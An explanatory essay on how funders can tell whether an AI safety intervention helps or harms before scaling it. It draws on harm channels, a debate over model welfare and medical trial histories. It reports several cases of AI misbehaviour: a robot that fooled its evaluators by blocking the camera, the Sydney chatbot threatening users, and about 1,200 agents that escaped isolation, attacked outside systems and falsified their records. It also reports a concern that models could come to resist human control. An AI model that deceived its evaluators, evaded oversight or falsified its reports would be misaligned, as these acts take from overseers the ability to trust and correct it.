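# Finding out whether an AI safety intervention helps or harms before scaling it up

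## The choice between scaling, studying and stopping

AI safety work aims to lower the chance that artificial intelligence causes serious harm. It includes research on making AI models behave as their developers intend, tests for dangerous abilities, campaigns for laws, and courses that train people to do any of these things. An intervention is a single piece of this work with its own budget and people. Many interventions begin as a pilot or a first grant, and somebody later has to decide whether to expand them. Good intentions aren't enough to settle that decision, since people who have spent years funding this work say openly that some of it may leave the world worse off.

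In a hypothetical case, a foundation spends $1 million a year on a small team that tests two developers' new AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, before release. The developers like the tests, and the team asks for $20 million to offer them to the whole industry. One board member worries that a developer whose model passes may treat the pass as proof of safety, drop its own checks and release the model sooner.

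The foundation can expand the programme now, hold it at its present size and pay for research into whether the tests help or harm, or end it and spend the money on something else. If the tests do harm, expanding the programme spreads the damage from two developers to an industry. Research takes money and time, and during that time a good programme reaches two developers when it could have reached twenty. Ending the programme loses whatever good it would have done, which may be a lot if the tests help.

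### Net effect, sign and expected value

A town council's decision to close a street beside a school to through traffic has the same parts. The closure reduces traffic past the school gate but increases it on the streets on either side. Its *net effect* is everything it changes, good minus bad, compared with leaving the street open. If injuries in the town fall by a tenth that year, but would have fallen by a tenth anyway because petrol became more expensive, the net effect on injuries is zero. The council can't observe what would have happened if the street had stayed open, so it has to estimate it.

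The *sign* of the net effect is positive if the closure helps and negative if it harms. *Scaling* means expanding an intervention from a small trial or first grant to the size at which most of its effect occurs, which for the council might be forty streets. The sign can change during scaling. Drivers turn into a quiet road nearby when one street is closed, but they may all end up on the road past the hospital if the council closes forty.

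A *credence* is the probability a person assigns to a claim. Suppose a councillor has a credence of 70% that forty closures would help, and thinks they would prevent ten injuries a year if they help and cause five extra if they harm. The *expected value* is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Here it is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5 injuries prevented a year. This is an average over many decisions with the same odds, so no actual year will match it.

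The relevant comparison for the foundation is what would happen if it did not pay for the tests. The developers might buy similar tests themselves, and the testers would have other jobs, possibly also in AI safety. A count of dangerous abilities found before release does not account for these alternatives.

### Doubt about size and doubt about sign

A funder faces *sign uncertainty* when a programme has an appreciable probability of helping and an appreciable probability of doing harm. This differs from being sure that the programme helps but unsure how much. A footnote in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, a 2020 post from one of the largest funders of AI safety work, illustrates the difference with a hypothetical $1 million grant. If the grant has a 60% chance of almost no impact and a 40% chance of creating 100 units of social benefit, its expected value is 40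 units, or one unit for every $25,000. If 20 percentage points of the probability shift from almost no impact to 100 units of damage, the expected value falls to 20 units, and each unit costs $50,000.

The second grant is still twice as likely to help as to harm, and its expected value is positive. But a funder with a limited budget compares each grant with the other things the money could do, and sets a bar. If the bar is 30 units per $1 million, only the first grant, which cannot backfire, passes.

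The bar also affects whether research is worth funding, because research has value for this choice only if some result would change the funder's decision. The table keeps the bar at 30 units per $1 million and, for simplicity, allows only two possible values for the true net effect, the low figure and the high one.

| Possible net effect (units per $1 million) | If the low figure is true | If the high figure is true | Could research change the choice? |
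|---|---|---|---|
| +50 or +150 | Expand | Expand | No |
| +10 or +60 | End | Expand | Yes |
| −100 or +5 | End | End | No |
| −100 or +100 | End | Expand | Yes, and it could prevent harm |

In the top row, the funder should expand without finding out whether the benefit is 50 or 150. In the row with −100 and +5, the funder does not know whether the programme helps or harms, but a study would not change the decision because the programme falls short of the bar either way. (The study might still matter to another funder with a lower bar, or help someone design a better programme.) Doubt about whether a programme helps or harms is therefore a reason to run a study before this decision only if a good result could lead the funder to expand.

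### Crucial considerations

In his 2014 talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a *crucial consideration* as one that would overturn a person's conclusions about where to direct effort, rather than slightly shift an estimate. He pictured a hiker with a map and a compass who is working out how much water to pour away in order to walk faster. Then the hiker notices that the compass magnet has come loose. The needle could be pointing anywhere, so the careful work on the exact heading is worthless.

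For the foundation, the discovery that developers drop their own checks after a pass could be a fact of this kind. The trouble, on Bostrom's account, is that such considerations often come in series, each one reversing the last. He called a series of this sort a deliberation ladder, and one of his examples concerned funding for nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules:

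- It promises better medicine and cleaner energy, so fund it.
- It could also yield new weapons of mass destruction, so don't.
- Somebody will develop it sooner or later, and better that responsible people do, so fund it after all.
- The responsible people are already ahead, and more money would only shorten the time left to prepare, so hold back.
- Serious preparation starts only once a big project is under way, and a project that starts earlier takes longer to finish, so start at once.
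- Superintelligent AI, if it came first, could remove the dangers of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do nothing about the dangers of AI, so oppose the funding.
- Open opposition would turn scientists against the people who voice it, so befriend the nanotechnologists and nudge them towards safeguards.

Bostrom saw no clear reason to think the ladder ended there. He suspected that people meet such ladders most often when they try to weigh every consequence, however distant. Someone trying to have a healthy family and a decent career can draw on the experience of billions of people who tried the same thing, but nobody has comparable experience of steering the long-run future.

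He therefore proposed asking first whether the world would be better with more or less of some broad quantity, before asking how much better or how anyone could change it. He tentatively favoured slower progress in computer hardware and faster progress on controlling AI. He found it very hard to tell whether more economic growth would be good or bad. He suggested that even a departmental secretary who sets up a handy mailing list for computer scientists might make the world worse in expectation by slightly speeding up AI. The example was partly a joke, but it shows that the reasoning applies even to small, helpful acts once every indirect effect counts.

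He tentatively advised avoiding hasty acts, especially irreversible ones, and doing more analysis. He also warned against changing course too sharply with each new argument, since people who keep discovering crucial considerations should expect to discover more.

### How the question reached AI safety funding

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, began funding AI safety in 2015. In 2020 Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote that year's post with the two grants, explained why it was hard to spend money well on AI governance, meaning the laws, norms and institutions that shape how AI affects society. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might increase that risk by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. He could not say with confidence whether achieving the goal would be good or bad, a doubt known as sign uncertainty,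 and he also had the usual doubt about whether a grant could achieve it. He had met sign uncertainty more often in governance than in grants for technical safety research, though he thought the technical grants had some too.

Because of this doubt, much of the money went to research into which goals were worth pursuing, and to training and institutions that might be useful whatever the answer turned out to be. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (Berger and Oehlsen, 2025) describes the same early pattern and adds that Open Philanthropy knowingly funded people who disagreed with one another. For example, two groups it supported produced papers that suggested opposite answers to whether language models make biological attacks easier. By 2025 the funder was still uncertain but had decided to act while it learned. It was backing a wider range of work, including technical safeguards and policy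 proposals, and changing course as results came in.

The sums at stake have since grown. According to a list of AI safety funders kept by Manifund, a grantmaking platform, Coefficient Giving donated $409 million in this area in 2025 and is expected to donate $1 billion in 2026. The total for all listed funders is roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with a little double counting where one funder gives through another. Coefficient Giving is also looking for founders to start new and larger projects, through a call named *Project Tailwind*. This funding may not last. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose most of their value within two years, and suspects that much of the wealth behind AI safety funding would be lost too. A funder who expects this has a reason to spend sooner, and so may be less willing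 to wait for a two-year study.

### Two answers

One answer to the foundation's problem is that research is unusually valuable when an intervention might do harm. A funder unsure only about the size of a benefit risks wasting the grant, but one unsure whether the intervention helps or harms also risks doing damage, which scaling multiplies. A study that catches the mistake in time prevents both the waste and the damage. Bostrom's call for more analysis fits this view, as does *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which urges funders to pay for research that reduces uncertainty relevant to decisions.

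Ordinary measures of success cannot replace such a study. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (Brinkman et al., 2026) uses the term "hidden failure" for a project that has users, citations and funding but achieves nothing or makes matters worse. The foundation's testing programme could be a hidden failure. The developers like the tests, but they would like them just as much if a pass gave them an excuse to release sooner.

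The opposing answer is that some of this doubt cannot be reduced, so research and waiting gain little. Holden Karnofsky, who had moved from Open Philanthropy to the AI company Anthropic, put the doubt strongly in a 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Asked whether someone working on AI safety could be 60% confident of doing good, or only 51%, he said he tended to think the odds were worse than 51 to 49. Each time he returned to an intervention he found new reasons for and against it, and he expected further reflection to push the odds closer to even. Philosophers use the word cluelessness for having no justified view on which of two actions has the better overall consequences. If the foundation is in that position, a year-long study will leave it no better able to choose. The lost year may also matter. *Artificial General Intelligence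 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which also tells decision-makers to accept that some uncertainty is irreducible, notes that some heads of leading AI companies forecast human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. On that timetable, many of the preparations it describes may not be ready in time, even without a delay.

Karnofsky's near-even odds, though, concern the effect of a person's work on everything that will ever happen, over billions of years. He said that handing out bed nets against malaria would be just as uncertain by that measure. For effects over the next few decades, his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested odds of about 60 to 40 for some technical work, provided the work made any difference, which Wiblin thought unlikely. Karnofsky accepted that such odds become more reasonable as the scope shrinks.

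He also expected that doubling all AI safety work at once would do better than 51 to 49, because the errors of many projects partly cancel. If 1,001 projects each had a 51% chance of helping, and their errors were independent, the helpful ones would outnumber the harmful ones about 74% of the time. But projects that all rest on the same mistaken idea about AI would fail together, and a foundation with one programme has no other projects to offset its errors.

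The disagreement therefore depends partly on which doubt the foundation has in mind. A researcher could find out whether developers drop their own checks after a pass, but has no way to observe whether the world will be better off in a thousand years because the tests existed. The first doubt can be studied because it concerns what a few companies do over a year or two.

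## Listing the ways the intervention could do harm

A *harm channel* is a specific causal route by which an intervention meant to help could do harm. "The tests might backfire" is too vague to check. The board member worries that developers will drop their own checks after a model passes the tests. That worry becomes a channel once somebody adds the last step, in which a developer releases a model with a danger that those checks would have caught. Each entry in the list also needs the condition under which the harm outweighs the benefit, and something a person could observe if the channel were operating.

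Working out the condition often takes only a little arithmetic. Suppose developers' own checks catch 60 of every 100 dangerous abilities, the foundation's tests catch 50, and the tests are just as likely to catch an ability that the developers missed as one that they found. Together they catch 80, because the tests find half of the 40 that the developers miss. If a developer drops its own checks, the tests alone catch only 50. If a share *d* of developers do so, the average is 80 − 30*d*, which falls below the original 60 once *d* passes two-thirds. The programme can therefore still help when many developers become complacent, but that number would be much smaller if the tests mostly found dangers that the developers would have found anyway. Complacency can be tracked by comparing how much staff time developers spend on their own checks before and after they first pass the foundation's tests.

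### False reassurance

Passing a test is only one source of misplaced confidence. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes several others that could arise from work on alignment, defined there as how far an AI system acts as its developer intends. A method may appear to work when it has failed. In one experiment, a robot being trained to grasp objects learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the people judging it. A method may also work on current models but fail on more capable ones, so governments see little danger and put off laws they will need later. Some companies may also do safety work mainly to look responsible.

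Guest and colleagues' most uncomfortable example is the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023. The chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, insulted and threatened users. They think that Microsoft could have made it behave better with existing methods, and that the world may be better off because it didn't. Sydney did little damage and alerted many people to the alignment problem, whereas those methods might not work on later models.

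In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023), who helped develop RLHF, doubts that superficial failures push companies into deeper fixes. He expects a company with this kind of problem to apply the easy fix a little later or find a cruder one. If he is right, Sydney's faults served as a warning but did not lead to better engineering. A funder could check whether developers responded to embarrassing failures by changing how they build models or by patching the behaviour that made the news.

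### Speeding up AI capabilities

Christiano's method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training makes the first model more likely to give answers that the second scores highly. He worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a step towards supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily judge.

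RLHF also made models more useful. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a blog post about an early OpenAI model trained this way, notes that the model performed as well as one with about a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, also trained with RLHF, and within about two months it had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

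A safety method could do harm by speeding up the development of more powerful models. If the method improves a product, customers and investors may pay more for it, and developers may spend the money on models that arrive before anyone knows how to control them. The harm outweighs the benefit if the lost time would have improved safety more than the method does.

Oliver Habryka, who challenged Christiano in the comments, guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment, and that RLHF accounted for most of its success. Christiano at first found the figure implausible, but said he could probably agree after Habryka explained that he put all AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made ChatGPT's share 2–5%. Christiano estimated that holding ChatGPT back would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, and that his own work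 at OpenAI had brought it forward by a few days. Habryka thought the extra money would speed things up three to five times as much as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards general AI. They disagreed less about how much the work had sped up AI than about whether it was worth it.

Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about what would have happened without Christiano's work. Christiano argued that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good anyway. He also thought that a chatbot trained on examples of good conversations would have caused much the same sensation. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, which had apparently been trained on examples without RLHF, and judged it too badly behaved to be a viable product. This is some evidence for his view, but it relies on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft trained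 Sydney.

If others would soon have developed RLHF anyway, as Christiano argues in his defence, then his work did little either to speed up AI or to make it safer. In reply to a similar objection, he said that doing things sooner and differently still matters. That is true, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit.

Safety concerns may have sped up AI more by inspiring people to found companies than through any technique. Guest and colleagues note that these concerns played some part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies that have done most to advance AI. A warning that AI could be catastrophic is also a claim that it could be extremely powerful, and some people who believed the warning set out to build it themselves. Nobody can observe a world without these companies, so nobody knows whether less careful people would have reached the same point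 a year later. Guest and colleagues suspect that further warnings would add little to this effect, since AI's power already gets so much attention. A funder of AI safety courses can answer a narrower question by comparing how many graduates, and how many applicants who narrowly missed a place, are working to make models more capable three years later.

### Hastening deployment

Safety work can also bring forward the release of a model that already exists. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) divides problems by whether company leaders and policymakers can see and understand them. Leaders are unlikely to release a system with an obvious fault, so fixing the fault brings the release forward and leaves less time for the problems that leaders don't notice. Dai gives examples in a list called *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, including the human tendency to neglect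 risks while trying to do good, and the possibility that AI systems will coordinate so well that wealth and power become concentrated.

On this view, making an obscure problem obvious is almost as good as solving it. A project can also become harmful without changing. Work on an obscure problem helps until leaders start to take that problem seriously. After that, if other obscure problems remain, further progress may mainly bring release closer.

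Making a system safer can do harm by leading its developer to release it, even when the developer understands the risk perfectly. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from release but not safe enough for everybody else. Suppose release would bring 10 units of benefit to the developer and 20 to society as a whole, while a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 for the developer and 1,000 for society. The developer will release the system if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, but society gains only if the chance is below 2%. Research that lowers the chance from 15% to 5% leads the developer to release a system it would otherwise have kept back, with an expected loss to society of 30 units. Research that lowers the chance to 1% gives society an expected gain of 10.

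One reader doubted the main premise of Dai's post, that leaders won't release AI systems with obvious faults, and called it the "halt assumption". If leaders release such systems anyway, fixing the faults makes the systems better without bringing their release forward. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. The contract is weak evidence against the premise, since officials might accept an offensive chatbot and still refuse a system that could kill them. Another reader was suspicious of any argument that an improvement is bad because people will respond to it badly. Dai answered that the same suspicion would excuse work on AI capabilities, because a more capable system also does harm only if somebody releases it too early or fails to secure it.

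Christiano's case for RLHF suggests a different reply, that researchers may have to solve the obvious problems to learn how to solve the obscure ones. Past releases would help show whether fixing the obvious problems also speeds up deployment, which it does if developers hold models back over known faults and release them soon after the fix.

### The climb to Armageddon

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, take this line of thought much further. The three philosophers imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so it exchanges a few broken bones for a possible death, and a responsible bystander should refuse. Their argument that AI safety measures resemble the chalk has four premises:

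1. AI will at some point suffer a safety failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful one expects AI to be at its first failure, the worse one should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that one should expect AI to have at its first failure, because they postpone the failure while AI keeps improving.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things go worse.

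It follows that nobody should provide the safety measures. The argument does not apply to ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, which does not make the instruments more dangerous over time.

An optimist can reject the first premise and hold that safety will improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard relies at some point on fallible people or devices. They add that safety needs precision, whereas almost any careless use of great power does damage. Even if AI strengthens the safeguards enough to match the danger on average, danger will still get ahead at some moment, and the later this happens, the worse it will be.

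Someone else might challenge the second premise by accepting that the climber will fall and putting a net under her. The philosophers reply that nets have the same weaknesses as other safeguards and that undoing damage is harder than preventing it. But they concede that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea. The handles would help the climber get higher and also give her something to grab as she fell, so she might fall from a greater height yet come to less harm.

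Another objection is that the first failure is the wrong thing to look at. Cappelen and colleagues consider three versions of it. The first is that people might learn more from a bigger failure, and they answer that their reasoning applies again to every later climb. The second is that AI might do enough good along the way to make up for a final disaster, and they call relying on this a dangerous gamble. They find the third harder to dismiss. Suppose a terrorist is about to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and the police can save only the village. The police should plainly save it, even though the first attack will then be larger. Cappelen and colleagues agree that such cases need careful weighing, but they doubt that anyone can be so sure of disaster. They also point out that AI which seems safe may attract money that brings the disaster forward.

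The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Suppose AI without a safety measure is certain to fail and do 10 units of damage, while AI with the measure would fail later and do 100. If failure remains certain, the measure is a mistake. If the measure cuts the chance of ever failing to below 10%, it is worth having. If the later failure would do 1,000 units of damage, the chance has to fall below 1%, so it matters a great deal whether the damage has an upper limit. The philosophers give good reasons to think that perfect safety is out of reach, but a funder rarely needs perfection. It is more useful to ask whether a project only postpones a failure or also makes it less likely or less severe. Tests that lead a developer to abandon a dangerous design do more than postpone failure, but tests that lead it to patch only the fault they found may not.

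### Who controls the AI

Some measures lower the risk that humans lose control of AI by raising the risk that a few humans control everyone else. A government might, for example, license only two companies to build the most powerful systems. In a 2025 interview included in *Quotes*, an online collection of remarks about how AI safety work can backfire, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner explains that this is attractive because two companies can coordinate more easily than ten and are easier for a regulator to supervise. But she adds that small groups with great power have usually been bad for the rest of humanity.

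Whether the trade is worth making depends on how likely a catastrophic loss of control is. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Toner, said well-informed people's estimates run from 0.1% to 50%. Suppose the licensing law would halve that chance but add 2 percentage points to the chance that a small group seizes lasting power, and suppose the two outcomes are equally bad. If the chance of losing control starts at 50%, the law removes 25 points of risk and adds 2, but if it starts at 0.1%, the law removes only 0.05 points and still adds 2. The law reduces the combined risk only if the starting chance is above 4%.

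Supporters can answer that a regulator strong enough to supervise two companies can also restrain them. That is reassuring only if the government itself is not the group to fear and the regulator has overruled a licensed company on something important, which is worth watching for.

Even perfect alignment can do harm if the system's principal, the person or organisation whose wishes it follows, wants something terrible. Guest and colleagues give the example of a totalitarian government that uses AI for mass surveillance. Officials might hesitate to depend on unreliable systems, and a better alignment method would remove that hesitation. The method does more harm than good if unreliability was what held back people with bad aims and they go on to use the method heavily.

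For most commercial models the effect is the opposite. OpenAI is the principal for its GPT models and doesn't want customers to build weapons, so better alignment makes the models more likely to refuse such requests. This protection depends on OpenAI keeping control of the models' weights, the learned numbers needed to run or retrain a copy. Guest and colleagues cite research showing that anyone with a model's weights can largely remove its safety training for a few hundred dollars. A funder of alignment research can therefore watch who adopts a method and whether the weights of models that use it have leaked.

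### Political polarisation

Suppose the foundation also pays for advertisements supporting a law that would make its tests compulsory, and the advertisements feature politicians from only one party. The other party's supporters may begin to oppose the law because of who is asking for it. Both parties might have passed the law quietly, but now it fails, or the next government repeals it.

In an interview excerpted in *Quotes*, Holden Karnofsky thought this danger was greater in AI than in global health. Some people want to spend less on global health, but hardly anyone campaigns to make it worse. In AI, he said, there is some coalition that wants the opposite of whatever a person is trying to achieve. His evidence is anecdotal, drawn from many stories he has heard of people who did good safety work and annoyed somebody in the process.

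There is a reasonable case for campaigning loudly anyway, because legislators seldom pass laws that nobody asks for, and companies with money at stake may organise against a law however politely its supporters behave. The advertisements do harm if they lose more support than they gain among the people who will decide. Polling could reveal this by showing that support for the law fell among one party's voters where the advertisements ran but held steady elsewhere.

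### Protecting model welfare

Anthropic and Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, are arguing about whether measures against abuse of Anthropic's Claude models help or harm. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) introduced rules, in force since 12 November, that prohibit extreme, repeated cruelty towards the models with no apparent purpose. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026), the rules do not cover ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research, and the main response to abuse on Claude.ai and Claude Code is still to let Claude end the conversation. Anthropic says it is uncertain whether Claude has moral status, meaning interests that matter for their own sake. If Claude does, such measures may prevent suffering, and if it doesn't, they seem to have little downside.

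Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, thinks measures to protect AI models' welfare could do a great deal of harm. He concentrates on Claude's constitution, a document that Anthropic uses in training and that describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain. He fears that a model trained this way will learn to talk as though it may have feelings, then act as though people owe it freedoms and rights, and finally resist human control. Asked in a podcast interview whether Microsoft would protect its own models' welfare, he replied, "Not while I'm around," as TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) reports.

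Suleyman describes an incident earlier in 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents, supposedly isolated from one another, set up a message board, coordinated an attack on outside computer systems and falsified records of what they had done. He asks readers to imagine that the agents had also believed that people were violating their rights. The incident is good evidence that agents can escape control, but Suleyman does not attribute it to welfare training, so it does not support the claim that such training makes agents harder to control. Some people in AI safety have the opposite fear, that if models imitate human characters, strict control without any regard for their welfare might teach them to behave like resentful captives.

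A developer could study the danger to people by training two copies of a model, one with the welfare passages and one without, and comparing how they react when someone corrects them or switches them off. Nobody has a comparable method for measuring the benefit to Claude. Suleyman argues that consciousness is probably possible only in living things. He also points out that Anthropic trained Claude to express uncertainty about its moral status, so its doing so is not evidence of anything. By the same reasoning, if a developer trained a model to deny having feelings, its denial would not be evidence either.

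The argument also applies more strongly to some of Anthropic's measures than to others. The harm Suleyman describes begins in training, and a rule about how customers behave is not part of training. If experiments showed that the constitution's passages on moral status made Claude harder to control, Anthropic could remove them and keep the rule.

### Telling an open sign from an open size

Nearly every programme has some bad effects, so a long list of possible harms casts doubt on whether an intervention helps overall only if those harms could outweigh the benefits. A funder can check this by calculating the net effect twice, first with the lowest defensible figure for the benefit and the highest for each harm, and then with the highest for the benefit and the lowest for each harm. If the first total is negative and the second is positive, the intervention could help or harm overall, whereas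 two positive totals leave only the size of the net benefit uncertain.

In the testing example, the worst case is that every developer drops its own checks, and the number of dangers caught falls from 60 to 50. The best case is that no developer does, and the number rises to 80. The intervention could therefore help or harm. If the foundation's tests caught 70 dangers by themselves, even the worst case would be better than 60, and the foundation would only have to find out how much the tests help, as far as this channel is concerned.

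Anyone can make it look uncertain whether an intervention helps or harms by choosing an extreme enough figure, so each figure needs a reason behind it, such as a similar case or a series of steps that experts in the field find believable. The question of how likely each figure is comes later. The funder should also avoid counting the same harm twice. For instance, false reassurance and hastened deployment may both end in the same early release. The people who designed the programme are badly placed to do this alone, and Guest and colleagues recommend bringing in outside experts and asking some of them to attack the plan.

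### Redesigning the programme

A funder who finds it unclear whether a programme helps or harms overall can often change it to remove one of the ways it could do harm. Guest and colleagues are confident that such changes can make alignment work very beneficial overall. *Quotes* is more pessimistic, because an intervention with none of the known harms may still have some that nobody has discovered. The table lists changes that Guest and colleagues suggest, with the drawback of each.

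| Channel | Possible change | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Faster capabilities | Share findings that would also help to build stronger AI only with people working on safeguards | Fewer researchers can check the findings |
| False reassurance | Say whether a method is likely to work on more capable models, and keep models on the developer's servers so that it can withdraw them | Outsiders can't study the weights |
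| Hastened deployment | Support a licensing law that lets a regulator block risky releases | A later government could misuse the power |
| A bad principal | Protect weights from theft and limit their publication | Fewer people control the strongest systems |

The last two changes may concentrate power, so a redesigned programme needs a new list of channels.

The foundation could offer its tests only to developers that agree to keep up their own checks and report the staff time they spend on them. Some would refuse. If half did, the average number of dangers caught would be 70, with 80 for the developers that accept and 60 for those that refuse. The original programme might have reached 80 or ended at 50. Even under the new terms, a developer in a hurry could keep its staff on the checks but tell them to be less thorough, so the foundation would need to look at what the checks find as well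 as how long they take.

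## Putting a probability on harm

The foundation's board knows that the tests could do harm, but not how likely harm is. It can take a starting probability from fields that test their interventions, then adjust it using the judgement of people who know AI safety. It also has to allow for the fact that it noticed the programme because somebody's estimate made it look good.

### How often new treatments turn out worse

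Medicine has the longest record, because doctors often compare treatments in randomised trials, where chance decides which patient gets which treatment. *New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) pooled 743 such trials with 297,744 patients. Slightly more than half of the new treatments did better than the established ones and slightly less than half did worse, but few were much better. On average, a new treatment reduced deaths by about 5%, and the success rate had not changed in half a century.

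Researchers publish favourable results more readily than unfavourable ones, so Djulbegovic and colleagues limited themselves to four collections that listed every trial from the start, published or not. Most of the trials concerned cancer, all were publicly funded, and they made up less than 1% of all randomised trials.

Most of the trials compared the new treatment with an older one, and a drug can be worse than the old one but better than no drug. A new treatment exactly as good as the old one also has an even chance of doing worse in a trial by luck. For both reasons, "slightly less than half" is not the chance that a new treatment hurts people who would otherwise get nothing. The average benefit looked larger in the trials that compared the new treatment with a placebo (a dummy treatment) or no treatment, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

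The near-even split also follows from the ethics of trials, because doctors should assign patients at random only when they don't know which treatment is better. The figure therefore describes interventions that informed people are unsure about. These include the foundation's tests, since a board member has described a believable way for them to backfire. The figure doesn't apply to a programme for which nobody can find a serious harm channel.

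### Harm discovered after wide use

A treatment that fails in its first large trial has hurt few people. The damage is greater when a practice spreads before anyone tests it properly.

Heart attack survivors who have extra heartbeats are more likely to die than those who don't. Encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so they seemed likely to save lives, and by 1989 more than 200,000 Americans were taking them. The final report of the *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), known as CAST, covers 1,498 heart attack patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. Doctors gave encainide to 432 of them and a matching placebo to 425, and flecainide to 323 and its placebo to 318. Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs were meant to prevent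 deaths from disturbed heart rhythm, but 43 patients on the drugs died this way, compared with 16 on placebo. Fainting and non-fatal heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so a doctor who tracked only those would not have seen the harm.

One warning came from a 1980 trial of a related drug, in which 9 of 49 patients on the drug died, compared with only one on placebo. The investigators attributed the difference to chance, the maker dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and the results stayed unpublished until 1993, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*.

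Nobody knows how many people drugs of this kind killed. Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* cites an estimate of tens of thousands of Americans a year in the late 1980s. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997) dispute this in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*. The newer drugs reached 20% of the market in early 1989, and their sales fell by 75% after CAST, but deaths from coronary disease declined steadily throughout. They concluded that 6,000 extra deaths a year would have shown up in the national figures. Their data are good evidence that the newer drugs did not cause a sudden rise in deaths, but weaker evidence that such drugs were safe, because total prescriptions did not grow, and switching patients from one harmful drug to another would not have changed the death rate.

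Doctors had used steroids for head injury for more than 30 years, hoping to limit the swelling of the brain, and in one survey 64% of American trauma centres gave them for serious injuries. The CRASH trial set out to measure their effect. According to a summary from the trial, the risk of death in earlier trials, taken together, was about two percentage points lower with steroids. The 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) ran from six points lower to two points higher. Someone who relied on those earlier trials alone, and assumed that their errors followed a bell curve, would have put the probability of harm at about 16%.

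*Effect of intravenous corticosteroids on death within 14 days* (Roberts, Yates and colleagues, 2004) reports a trial in which doctors randomly gave 10,008 adults with head injuries either a steroid or a placebo for 48 hours. Within two weeks, 1,052 patients on the steroid had died (21.1%), compared with 893 on placebo (17.9%). The organisers had planned to recruit 20,000 people but stopped halfway. The gap remained at six months, when the death rates were 25.7% and 22.3%, according to *Final results of MRC CRASH* (2005).

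An outcome with a 16% probability happens about one time in six, so the harm alone does not prove that the earlier evidence was misleading. But the increase of three percentage points was outside the earlier interval. That could be bad luck, or the earlier trials could have been biased towards favourable results.

"Scared Straight" began in the 1970s at a New Jersey prison, where men serving life sentences tried to frighten teenagers out of crime with lurid accounts of prison life. A 1979 television documentary reported that 16 of 17 delinquents had stayed out of trouble for three months after a visit. The documentary had no comparison group, so viewers couldn't tell how many would have stayed out of trouble anyway. More than 30 American jurisdictions copied the programme, and versions appeared in Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany and Norway. It was popular partly because it was cheap,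 costing less than a dollar per participant in Maryland.

*Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) reviewed nine American trials that compared prison visits with doing nothing. The trials were small, with 946 participants in total. One randomised participants poorly, and another lost many of them. Without those two trials, a later edition, *'Scared Straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency* (2022), gives an odds ratio of 1.68 for reoffending. If 30 of every 100 teenagers would offend again without the visit, that ratio means about 42 would do so after it. The 95% interval runs from 1.10 to 2.58, so the size of the harm is uncertain but its direction is fairly clear. A trial of the original New Jersey programme had also suggested harm in 1982. In 2003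 Illinois nevertheless passed a law requiring Chicago's schools to set up prison tours for pupils at risk of committing crimes.

### Carrying the record over to AI safety

These three cases are well known because they went wrong, so they can't show how often harm occurs, but they do show how it can go unnoticed. The makers of the heart drugs measured extra heartbeats instead of deaths, the documentary had no comparison group, and the early steroid trials had too few patients. A count of dangerous abilities found before release has the same weakness as a count of extra heartbeats, because it may improve while actual harm increases.

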